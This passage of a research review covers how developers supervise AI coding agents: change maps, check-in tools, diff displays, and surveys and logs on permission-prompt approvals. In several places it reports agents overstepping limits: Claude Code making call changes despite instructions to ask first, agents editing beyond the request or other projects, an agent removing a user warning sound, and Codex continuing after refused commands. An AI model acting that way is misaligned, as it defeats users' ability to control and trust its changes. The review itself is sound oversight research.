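| The user finishes a block of code | They are between two pieces of work |
| The user runs the program | They are between two pieces of work |
| The user pastes more than one line | They are between two pieces of work |
| The user writes a comment | It may be a request |
| The user keeps some code selected for 15 seconds | They may have a question about it |

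After each event, GPT-4 looked at the nearby code and could offer help, edit the code or do nothing. If the user ignored an offer that followed a pause or a selection, Codellaborator waited longer the next time.

Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, using a different version of the assistant for each. One version waited for prompts, and another acted unprompted. The full version also acted unprompted, but added its own visible cursor, a bubble with messages such as "Writing code...", and chat threads attached to particular lines.

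| Average | Waited for prompts | Acted unprompted | Acted unprompted, with cursor, status and threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, rated 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions, rated 1 to 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Both unprompted versions were clearly more disruptive than the one that waited. According to the abstract, the cursor, status and threads reduced the disruption, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 could be due to chance (p = 0.131). The difference in awareness between those two versions was not significant either. Eight participants said that seeing the assistant's cursor or status helped them follow what the assistant was doing, while a few found this distracting. The evidence that these features help is therefore mostly what participants said.

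Participants spent less time on each response when the assistant acted unprompted, but tasks took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions. The unprompted messages may have needed less reading, since many only acknowledged a finished block and offered more help. The researchers didn't test what participants understood, and some participants worried that they understood less.

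Some timing rules worked better than others. Participants used 53% of the 398 unprompted actions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They responded most often after pasting several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). They ignored about half of the messages that followed a finished block of code. Pauses in typing were a poor signal for when to act, because people were often thinking hard.

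The paper also reports that 33% of disruptions happened while people were implementing their plans, more than at any other stage. But 38% of all interactions happened at that stage, so it was not unusually prone to disruption. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions, probably because people who have just seen an error message are glad of help.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fifteen professional developers spend five days of real work using an assistant that offered to improve their code at three kinds of moment. The developers opened 52% of the offers that came after a commit and 46% of those that came after a vague prompt. They opened only 31% of the offers that came after they had declined an AI edit and dismissed 62%, and one developer compared these offers to advertising.

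The researchers did not randomize the timing, and the three kinds of offer had different content, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Only 35 offers came after vague prompts, too few to distinguish a rate of 46% from one of 52%. Opening a suggestion also does not show that the developer benefited from it, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions reliable. Developers took 45 seconds to respond to code in chats that the assistant had started and 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves, but they may have saved harder problems for their own chats.

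A commit seems a sensible time for an agent to mention that reset links last 24 hours, because a developer who has just committed code is already judging finished work. When the agent makes the commit itself, the user may be away, and the message would have to wait until they return.

### Rasoi's map of the program

A coding agent may change dozens of files. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows such changes on a map, where boxes stand for parts of the program and outside services, and arrows show how they depend on each other or pass data. After the agent makes an edit, Rasoi compares the new map with the previous one, colors what was added, modified or removed, and counts the changes in a legend.

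The user can zoom from the whole system down to individual components. For the shop, the widest view would show the website, its customers and the email service. A closer view would show a new password reset box with an arrow to the login module, which would be marked as modified.

Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects, with agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service more robust. Rasoi's legend showed "-1", and the developer discovered that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a website's code into modules. The map showed no new boxes, so the developer became suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken. A third found that the agent had not updated the scripts that load and evaluate data, which explained why a model's results had barely improved.

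In the last two cases, the problem was something the agent had failed to do. Such omissions are hard to find in a diff because it doesn't mark lines that should have changed but didn't.

The study had no comparison group, so these developers might have found the same problems by reading a diff, running the program or questioning the agent. The researchers also did not list everything the agents had changed, so nobody knows how many surprises the map missed. The map could miss some because the coding agent supplies it. Rasoi instructs the agent to describe the program's structure after a change, and a separate program checks the description before Rasoi displays it. If the agent fails to detect that it has affected a part of the program, it may leave that part out or repeat the old description.

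In the survey afterwards, 11 of the 12 participants said they better understood how a change fitted into the whole system. Ten were more confident in their own understanding, but only two trusted the agent more. Sahni and colleagues consider this the right result, since an oversight tool should support people's judgement instead of reassuring them. But participants in the gym study were also confident about code that contained defects, so greater confidence is weak evidence that people understood more.

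Some participants wanted details that the map did not fully show, even when they zoomed in on its boxes. A physicist needed to know how changing a simulation's mesh would affect its magnetic field calculations. An engineer moving a project to a new database service needed a list of the functions that still used the old one. Eight of the 12 participants said Rasoi was most useful at particular moments, and they tended to open it after a large change or a failed attempt at debugging.

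### Vibe-GUIDE and a comparison group

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display against a comparison group. The tool places a graph beside the chat with the coding agent. Each box describes something the program does, such as detecting duplicate payments, and the arrows have labels such as "feeds into". A separate AI model draws the graph from the project's files, with a target of at most eight boxes. Boxes blink while the agent works on their files, and changed boxes stay highlighted until the user's next action.

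The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use the graph and chat, and eight to use the chat alone. All 16 used the same agent to extend Python-Markdown, a library that converts plain text into web pages. They had 15 minutes for each of three tasks, each building on the one before. They then answered questions about the program.

| Median | Graph and chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the features they had built (of 16 points) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
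| Questions on a feature they had not changed (of 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Points for relationships between parts (of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact locations in the code (of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The rows overlap, because the last two regroup all the points in the test.

The main measure, in the first row, shows no evidence that the graph improved understanding. With only eight people in each group, the study can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Both scores were low, although everyone had just built the features with the agent and all their programs had passed the tests.

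The graph users seemed to know more about how parts of the program were related and less about where things were in the code, though the 95% confidence intervals for both differences include zero. Chou and colleagues argue that knowing the relationships matters more, because people can search for a location they have forgotten. Participants could also consult their interface during the test, so graph users may have been reading the answers off the arrows. In that case, the result would show which facts each display makes easy to look up rather than what people had learned. An AI model graded the answers, and no human independently checked its grading.

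The clearest difference was in how long tasks took. People without the graph took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on later tasks than on their first, while graph users took about as long as before. The graph may have saved them from working out the program's structure again each time. However, the researchers had not planned this measure in advance and examined many others, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

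Graph users trusted the agent slightly less (17 against 18 on a scale from 4 to 20). They used the graph mainly to look around, and sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat. On 19 occasions the graph highlighted the parts that the agent had just changed. Participants opened or searched for one of those parts before their next request 9 times. All eight admitted to accepting at least some changes without really checking them, and passing tests gave them a reason to do so.

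### Hedwig's adjustable check-ins

Users who won't inspect every change might inspect a few if the agent stopped at the right ones. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) began with a survey of 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their understanding of the code, and 10 about security flaws. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

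The survey measured preferences and did not test whether milestone check-ins lead people to catch more mistakes. Shukla and colleagues also cite *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a 48-person experiment in which 81% of participants preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. The researchers chose end confirmation as the comparison because most current agents work that way. Since it was the only alternative, the 81% doesn't show which schedule of checkpoints people like best.

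The coding agent Hedwig tries to learn when each developer wants to be asked. A developer can set firm limits, such as a folder the agent must never edit, and a program outside the AI model enforces them. Softer advice, such as "reuse existing validation helpers", goes into the model's prompt when relevant.

For everything else, Hedwig calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each proposed action. It uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes or no answer:

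s = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃.

The 13 x's are features of the action, including its size, how much of the program it could affect, whether it concerns security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The w's are weights that Hedwig learns, and b is a constant. In the demonstration, Hedwig carried out actions that scored above 0.90 and listed them only in the session summary. It carried out actions that scored between 0.20 and 0.90 but flagged them for later inspection. It stopped to ask only when the score was below 0.20.

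After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights. The usual method changes each weight in proportion to (y − s) × x, where y is 1 if the developer approved and 0 if they refused, s is the score, and x is the weight's input. An answer that differs more from the score therefore changes the weights more. Scores at these check-ins are low, which means Hedwig predicts a refusal, so an approval always has more influence than a refusal. At a score of 0.15, an approval changes the weights by 0.85 units and a refusal by 0.15.

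Learning from approvals could be a problem if people approve carelessly. In the earlier invented example, a user who received 100 prompts noticed only 15% of the bad changes. Hedwig would learn from the other 85% that such changes are welcome, and might soon stop asking about them. It does record how carefully the developer reviews changes. Developers can also withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to a public interface, but they have to notice a problem first.

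Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive, rather than with real users. They trained Hedwig on 20 decisions from each, then gave it two small programming tasks with 11 edits in total. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same tasks with each developer's preferences written out as instructions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which edits called for a check-in.

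| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times and caught all 4 | Asked twice and caught 2 |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Did not ask |

For the cautious developer, Claude Code made two changes to how functions are called, although its instructions said to ask first. This is a good reason to enforce important limits outside the model. But Hedwig asked the permissive developer four unnecessary questions. Each result comes from a single run, and the counts exclude Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

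The reported weight on risky types of change also moved in the opposite direction to what one would expect. It moved towards automatic approval after training on the cautious developer, who refuses such changes, and towards asking after training on the permissive developer. The paper may have described the direction of the numbers the wrong way round, or other weights may compensate, but as printed the weights do not show that Hedwig learned what each developer wanted.

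The claims for the four tools rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Tool | What a comparison supports | What rests on users' impressions | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codellaborator | People rate an assistant that acts unprompted as more disruptive | A visible cursor and status make it easier to follow | Whether users notice more mistakes |
| Rasoi | Nothing, as there was no comparison group | Users understand changes and their own code better | Whether a diff would have worked as well |
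| Vibe-GUIDE | Main comprehension scores were similar; pace over later tasks differed | The graph makes structure and the place of a change easier to see | Whether users keep that knowledge for longer than a session |
| Hedwig | In one simulated run, it caught more of the needed check-ins than written instructions did | Developers want check-ins at milestones | Whether it helps real users |

Codellaborator's disruption scores are also impressions, but they are more informative than praise for a single tool because the same people rated all three versions.

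### One change in lines, structure and behavior

The displays also differ in what they can show. The shop's password reset is a useful example because it contains several kinds of surprises: a 24-hour limit, a new library, an edited login module, and a link that works twice.

An ordinary line-by-line diff shows the first three exactly. It also includes the code responsible for the fourth, though the owner would have to work out that nothing cancels a used link. The drawback is that the owner has to read through the diff, and *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) cites research showing that reviewers spend more time on the first file than on the last. Tools such as GitHub list files alphabetically, so the login code might get more attention than the reset code just because it comes first in the alphabet.

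Line diffs can also make users read changes that don't affect what the code does. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) gives examples such as new comments and formatting. The paper's tool leaves these out by comparing the grammatical structure of the two versions instead of their text. This shortens the diff, but it would also hide a comment in which the agent explained why it chose 24 hours.

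A structural view arranges the change by how parts of the program connect. For the password reset, it would show the new library and the shared login routine at a glance. It would probably hide the 24-hour limit, since a box labelled "password reset" looks the same whether links last an hour or a week. It also would not show that a link works twice.

Gyawali and colleagues' tool, CG-Diff, combines line-by-line changes with the structure of the code. It groups changed functions by which ones call each other, so a reviewer can read a function and then the functions it relies on, even when they are in different files. The researchers examined 15 pull requests by hand and found 110 functions that a reviewer needed to read to understand the function calling them. Of these, 58 were in a different file from the caller. The approach suits some changes better than others because it depends on changed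 functions calling each other. In the median pull request of 7,490 studied, only 30% of changed functions were connected to another changed function.

Seven developers reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another on GitHub. With CG-Diff, they used the groups as a table of contents and clicked from one function to the next. On GitHub, they relied more on scrolling and searching, and one gave up looking for a function. Their summaries of the changes were about equally good with both tools. The findings are based on what participants did and said, and the study didn't count how many mistakes they caught.

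CG-Diff could show the same function in several groups, and one reviewer couldn't tell whether the code was repeated in the program or only in the display. Code outside any function was easy to overlook, and another reviewer thought some changes were missing. Programmers often put settings such as a link's lifetime outside functions, so a reviewer might overlook the 24-hour limit.

A behavioral view shows what the program does. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that has an AI model write tests, runs them on the old and new versions of a program, and reports any difference in the results. This would suit the login module, because the owner expects logging in to work as before, so any difference is worth checking. It is less useful for the reset page, which has no old version to compare with. A test that used the same reset link twice would show only that both attempts worked, and someone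 would still have to specify that the second should fail.

The owner could also try the feature. *VibeJam* (2026) describes an interface that lets users preview an agent's changes on a running website before they accept or reject the lines in the diff. Clicking a reset link twice takes less than a minute and requires no knowledge of code. Finding the 24-hour limit this way is much harder, because the owner would have to wait a day or run a test that moves the clock forward. The owner would not notice the new library as long as it worked.

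| View | What it reveals about the reset | What it hides or buries | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | The exact limit, the library and every edit to the login code | How the edits fit together, and what the code will do when it runs | Grows with the number of lines, and requires knowledge of code |
| Structure | The library and the link between reset and login | The 24-hour limit and the link that works twice | Short to read, but the reader must trust the map and understand its parts |
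| Behavior | The link that works twice, and changes to logging in, if someone tests for them | The library, and anything nobody tries | Low for one visible action, higher for rare cases or delays |

These entries are inferred from how the displays work. None of the studies showed people the same change in all three forms and counted what they noticed. The closest evidence on behavioral views concerns live programming, in which the editor shows a program's results while the user edits it. According to *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, live programming may reduce both over-reliance and needless rejection of good code by making checking easier. The review cites an experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), published before coding agents were common.

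None of the three views presents the 24-hour limit as a decision. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) proposes a display, called a semantic diff, that might do so. When an agent copies a formula down a column, hundreds of cells change, but the user needs to understand only the formula, what it depends on and which cells it covers. The paper suggests that coding agents could likewise show the function or design decision behind a set of changed lines. For the shop, a single entry could read "Reset links expire after 24 hours, for all customers" and link to the line that sets the number.

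The owner could read that entry in seconds and change the number if it was wrong. But like an agent's written summary, a semantic diff would include only the choices that a model identified, so the owner would still need access to the full diff.

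## Surveys and observation of developers supervising agents

Outside controlled experiments, people choose what to check. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent in early 2025 to work on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in programs the developers had contributed to before. The developers reviewed the diff after 67% of the agent's responses that changed code, and the written explanation after 31%.

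The developers also followed the agent live, step by step, for 84% of their prompts. For 23% of prompts, they did not check diffs or explanations any further. Afterwards, they ranked detailed explanations of code changes last among the tool's features. Several found the explanations too long, and one missed a documentation link inside a long answer and searched the web for it. If a closing summary mentioned the 24-hour links, developers like these would skip it about two times in three.

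Most participants had never used a coding agent, and all were thinking aloud on a video call. The researchers had also told them to use the AI for everything they could. Agents now work for much longer at a time, and few people would watch an hour-long run from start to finish.

### Familiar and unfamiliar work

What developers check seems to depend on how well they know the work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers on tasks of their own choosing and surveyed 99 others. Nine of those observed worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked on something unfamiliar. They did not necessarily read the code, but they tried out the program and watched the agent's decisions sceptically, and two refused libraries the agent proposed installing. The last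 developer, also doing unfamiliar work, wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the program's structure.

It makes sense that people read less code when they can't easily tell a good line from a bad one. In the password reset, developers who worked like those three might well reject the new library and never see the 24-hour limit. But three people is a very small sample, and all three could judge their work by looking at an interface, which may have affected how much code they read as much as familiarity did. The paper also lists one of the nine as an expert in one place and as working outside their field in another.

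*The Vibe Paradox* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that familiarity with a project keeps people reading its code. Participants looked at the running app in 83% of their rounds with an agent, compared with 47% with non-agentic AI. After dealing with the AI's output, they turned to the code 32% of the time with the agent and 76% with the non-agentic AI. With the agent, they most often went straight from the prompt to the app. The comparison is uneven because some participants used the agent on their own projects and the other AI on a legacy program. But these participants often skipped the code even though they knew their projects.

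Developers in both earlier studies kept control partly by handing over little at a time. Two of Huang and colleagues' participants had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. Kumar and colleagues found that developers who divided an issue into steps resolved 83% of their issues, while those who handed over the whole issue resolved 38%. The developers chose their own approach, so the issues they divided may have been ones they understood better.

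### Reading the code and waving through the actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

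The survey asked about seven types of action. The share of people who often approved requests without studying them was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet and connected services (36%). Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake, but approving access to passwords this way is harder to defend.

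Wu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of checking differ because a diff shows a change that has already been made and can still be reviewed later. To answer a permission prompt, the developer has to predict, in the middle of other work, what a command will do. The command's effects may never appear in the code, and only 20% of respondents kept logs of agent actions or audited them. Respondents who inspected diffs did look more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. But those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more without looking, so the people who delegate the most may give prompts the least attention.

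Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked only at the name of the file or the command. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

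The interviews also show that permissions can be too coarse to express what the user wants. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects as well. Another refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. It stopped asking but kept working, and the user could not tell whether it had respected the refusals or worked around them. Refusing one command doesn't tell the agent whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

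### Why knowing about incidents did not go with more care

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of problems with agents, such as leaked passwords or deleted data, were more likely to report approving actions without close review. Of the 147 respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The odds were about three times as high in the first group, and 2.8 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited.

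This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The causation could run the other way, because someone who lets an agent work freely has more chances to find a password written into its code, which the survey counted as a worrying practice. Heavy users may also hear more stories and face more prompts. The adjustment accounts for this only partly, because the survey did not ask how many prompts people received. Some people also tick more boxes than others on any questionnaire, which can make unrelated answers look connected.

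Wu and colleagues also suggest that people who know agents well may stop relying on prompts and watch the work instead. Of the respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. If these were the people who had stopped relying on prompts, their approvals would look careless even though their overall supervision was not. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing incident reports to a random half of a group of developers and recording how everyone in the group handled prompts afterwards. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that "horror stories" had made them more cautious, so the effect may differ from person to person.

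The same pattern appeared among the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Compared with other developers, they reported more often approving six of the seven types of action without checking them. Whatever the cause, companies can't assume that people in high-stakes jobs are reading the prompts.

### How much freedom, and for whom

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). 53% of respondents chose 4 or 5 for testing, and 34% did for planning. But scores differed much more between people than between activities. Some developers gave high scores to nearly everything and others gave low ones, which accounted for 27.6% of the variance in scores. Average differences between activities accounted for 2.1%.

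A company that sets one level of autonomy for testing and another for planning would therefore suit few of its users well. Each developer's preferred level may still vary from task to task. The other 70.3% of the variance, which belongs to neither source, includes both measurement error and each person's own pattern, such as allowing wide autonomy over documentation and none over the database. Shukla and colleagues likewise concluded from their survey that the same programmer may want strict control over some files and very little over others. Some of the 27.6% may also come from people who prefer high numbers on any scale.

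### When developers want to be asked

The two large surveys agree fairly well about which situations call for the developer:

| Situation | What developers said | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code | 65% wanted a check-in | Wu and colleagues |
| Ambiguous instructions | 57% wanted a check-in | Wu and colleagues |
| Requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 77% checked these more carefully | Salerno and colleagues |
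| Unexpected requests | 64% checked these more carefully | Salerno and colleagues |
| Reading without changing anything | 98% were more willing to allow it | Salerno and colleagues |
| Work in an isolated or controlled environment | 82% were more willing to allow it | Salerno and colleagues |
| Access with clear limits | 81% were more willing to allow it | Salerno and colleagues |

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act as the computer's administrator. Only 22% refused blanket permissions because they preferred to be asked each time.

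Wu and colleagues' respondents had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% had done so because of a risky or destructive command. Permission prompts are built mainly around risky actions, so they miss many of the problems that make developers intervene.

People tended to want check-ins where they had seen agents go wrong. Of those who had stepped in over unrequested changes, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. These preferences therefore reflect mistakes that people had noticed. A shop owner who never found out about the 24-hour links would have no reason to want the agent to ask about them. A check-in for ambiguous instructions would not help either if the agent did not classify "add a password reset feature"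 as ambiguous.

Developers also ignore suggestions that don't fit what they are doing. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Cursor's agent ended 62% of its responses by suggesting what to do next, and the developers took up 7% of these suggestions. Many were vague or proposed a new step while the developer was still unhappy with the last one. The few that developers replied to were more specific.

People who want an agent to ask before acting may still approve actions they should reject. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could write standing rules in advance mostly set them to "ask". These rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review the actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

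Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In two-thirds of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work. In 59%, they asked for limits on what the agent can touch, a clear view of what it does, or a way to undo it, sometimes in addition to reliability.

### Supervision as work

In that survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Both can be true because an agent takes over the typing and much of the routine work, so more of the developer's remaining work is judging what they did not do themselves, much as Bainbridge described in automated plants. The most demanding activities were making sense of code they had not written (59%), keeping track of what had changed in different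 files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

Developers skip some of this work when it gets too heavy. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to agree (correlation 0.22). The interruptions may have worn them out, or people who don't understand the code may find every question about it harder.

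Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, tried to describe the whole job. They watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The starting point was an older account by Sheridan of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The new framework has seven:

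- **Plan:** set the goal and limits. The plan also serves as the agent's first instructions.
- **Monitor:** watch the agent work.
- **Wait:** do something else while it works.
- **Review:** compare the result with what was wanted.
- **Teach:** tell the agent what to correct.
- **Manual fix:** correct it oneself.
- **Update assets:** record lessons in instruction files and other resources that agents will use later.

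The most revealing addition is waiting. Some developers directed other agents while they waited, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Kumar and colleagues' participants had followed nearly every run, but a developer who returns after an hour of doing something else must use the review to reconstruct what happened from whatever the agent left behind. One participant explained that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that the agent fills some gaps by guessing. These implicit decisions became visible only at review, so a developer who reviews in a hurry will keep them without knowing it.

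Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. The developers wanted to keep agents aligned with their intentions, get code of decent quality and continue to understand their own programs. They shifted effort into planning, had other agents monitor and review the work, and turned repeated corrections into permanent rules. One developer kept a file of every mistake the agent made and told the agent to add to it. Another had the narrowest relevant test run automatically after each edit, so that the agent got immediate feedback when it broke something.

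These strategies reduce repeated work, but somebody has to maintain the rules and decide what the reviewing agents should look for. The study can't show whether any of the strategies catches more mistakes. The researchers picked the threads with the most discussion of supervision, and they showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking them to draw the diagrams, which may have influenced the drawings.

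### What developers report and what observers see

Both observation and developers' own accounts suggest that agents make changes users didn't request. Kumar and colleagues saw the agent make unsolicited changes after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for code changes. Eight of Huang and colleagues' 13 participants said agents might do more than they asked, such as creating extra files or installing packages. These figures, like the 51% who had stepped in because of unrequested changes, show that the problem is familiar, but they don't measure how often it happens in everyday use, for which session logs are better evidence.

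Some findings appear to conflict because researchers count different things. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents mid-task, whereas Kumar and colleagues' participants stopped the agent early on only 11% of prompts. Both can be true, because a developer who stops the agent on one prompt in ten could still be among the 69%.

Other self-reports are harder to accept. In the permissions survey, 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Of the survey sample, 73% felt they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues cite a logged approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. Such a high rate is consistent with users approving requests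 without reading them carefully or fully understanding them, but careful users would also approve most requests if their agents mostly made sensible ones.

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared what they saw with what developers believe. They observed 14 students and professionals, mostly using chat assistants such as ChatGPT instead of agents, and labelled each of 2,013 actions with any cognitive bias they thought it showed. They found one in 56% of the actions that involved AI. From their counts, the rate for other actions was 44%. (The abstract says that AI interactions made up 56.4% of the biased actions, but the counts give 46%.)

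The most common label on AI-related actions was "instant gratification", which includes accepting code because it runs. The second most common was "suggester preference", which includes automation bias. One participant pasted in a whole dashboard from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool and got a version without errors after seven minutes.

The researchers also surveyed 22 other developers about how often such biases occur. More than half thought that eight of the 15 types occur often or always. Suggester preference was not among the eight, although the observers had seen it frequently. The eight did include "resort to default" (keeping the default option without looking for alternatives), which the observers never recorded. They may have missed it because a person who accepts a default without thinking does nothing that an observer can write down.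 The same is true of a person who accepts an agent's implicit decision.

The bias labels need caution because they hardly predicted which actions developers would undo within the hour. Developers undid about 30% of the AI-related actions that carried a label and, by the same counts, about 29% of those that didn't. The labels might still predict errors that surface later, but Zhou and colleagues did not follow the projects that far.

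None of these studies measured how many of an agent's mistakes people caught. In the gym experiment, nearly everyone checked something, but most still missed the silent defects. So even when people accurately report that they review carefully, that is weak evidence that they catch the agent's mistakes.

### Who is missing

Nearly all the people in these studies write software, and most are experienced. Kumar and colleagues' participants worked at Microsoft, which was promoting AI products at the time. Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 97 of the 99 were men. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users, which excluded anyone who had given up on agents because supervising them was too much trouble, so the true burden could be higher than they reported. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people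 had finished implausibly fast.

The largest gap in checking is among people who can't read code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software mainly by describing it to an AI, including non-coders, novices and professionals. The three groups had broadly similar views of the quality of AI-written code, and all recognised its limitations. But their ability to evaluate, debug and verify the code depended on experience. Another warning that AI makes mistakes would therefore add little for the shop owner, who probably knows this already but lacks a way to find the mistakes.

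The developers working on unfamiliar tasks were most like the owner, since they too judged the program mainly by using it. But they knew what a library was and why they might refuse one, and one of them could track down a fault with a debugger. Developers most wanted the agent to check in before changing security-sensitive code, but the owner might have no way to answer a question about the login module. None of these studies tested whether users like the owner would do better with questions about what customers will experience.

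## Company data and incident reports on approvals and review

Companies that run coding agents can record how users respond to permission prompts instead of relying on users' memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including complete Claude Code sessions. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

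More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic thinks new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the two groups probably differed in other ways. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who used it that heavily may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. It also notes that Claude Code required approvals by default at the time, so new users started with them whether or not they wanted them.

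Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message set off about 10 actions on average. At that rate, a user who interrupts in 9% of turns does so only about once in 110 actions. The logs don't show whether that user was watching during the other turns.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

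### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate can't show whether users read the requests they approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user would object to 10 of them. A user who reads every request carefully approves 99%, and a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The rates differ by only one percentage point, although only the careful user stopped the 10 unwanted requests.

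*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it receives, compared with 97% for users. Users' high approval rate is therefore not necessarily a result of boredom. Its rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because a better agent makes fewer requests that deserve refusal.

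According to the August announcement, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They probably read plans more carefully than single prompts, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan had 16 steps and the user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, the user would reject the plan 39% of the time without being any more attentive than with single prompts. Rejecting a plan also takes the user little effort.

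Other data suggest that users concentrate on planning. In the study of 400,000 sessions, an AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. The choice of 24 hours for the shop's links would probably count as an execution decision, because the agent makes it while writing the code.

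### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

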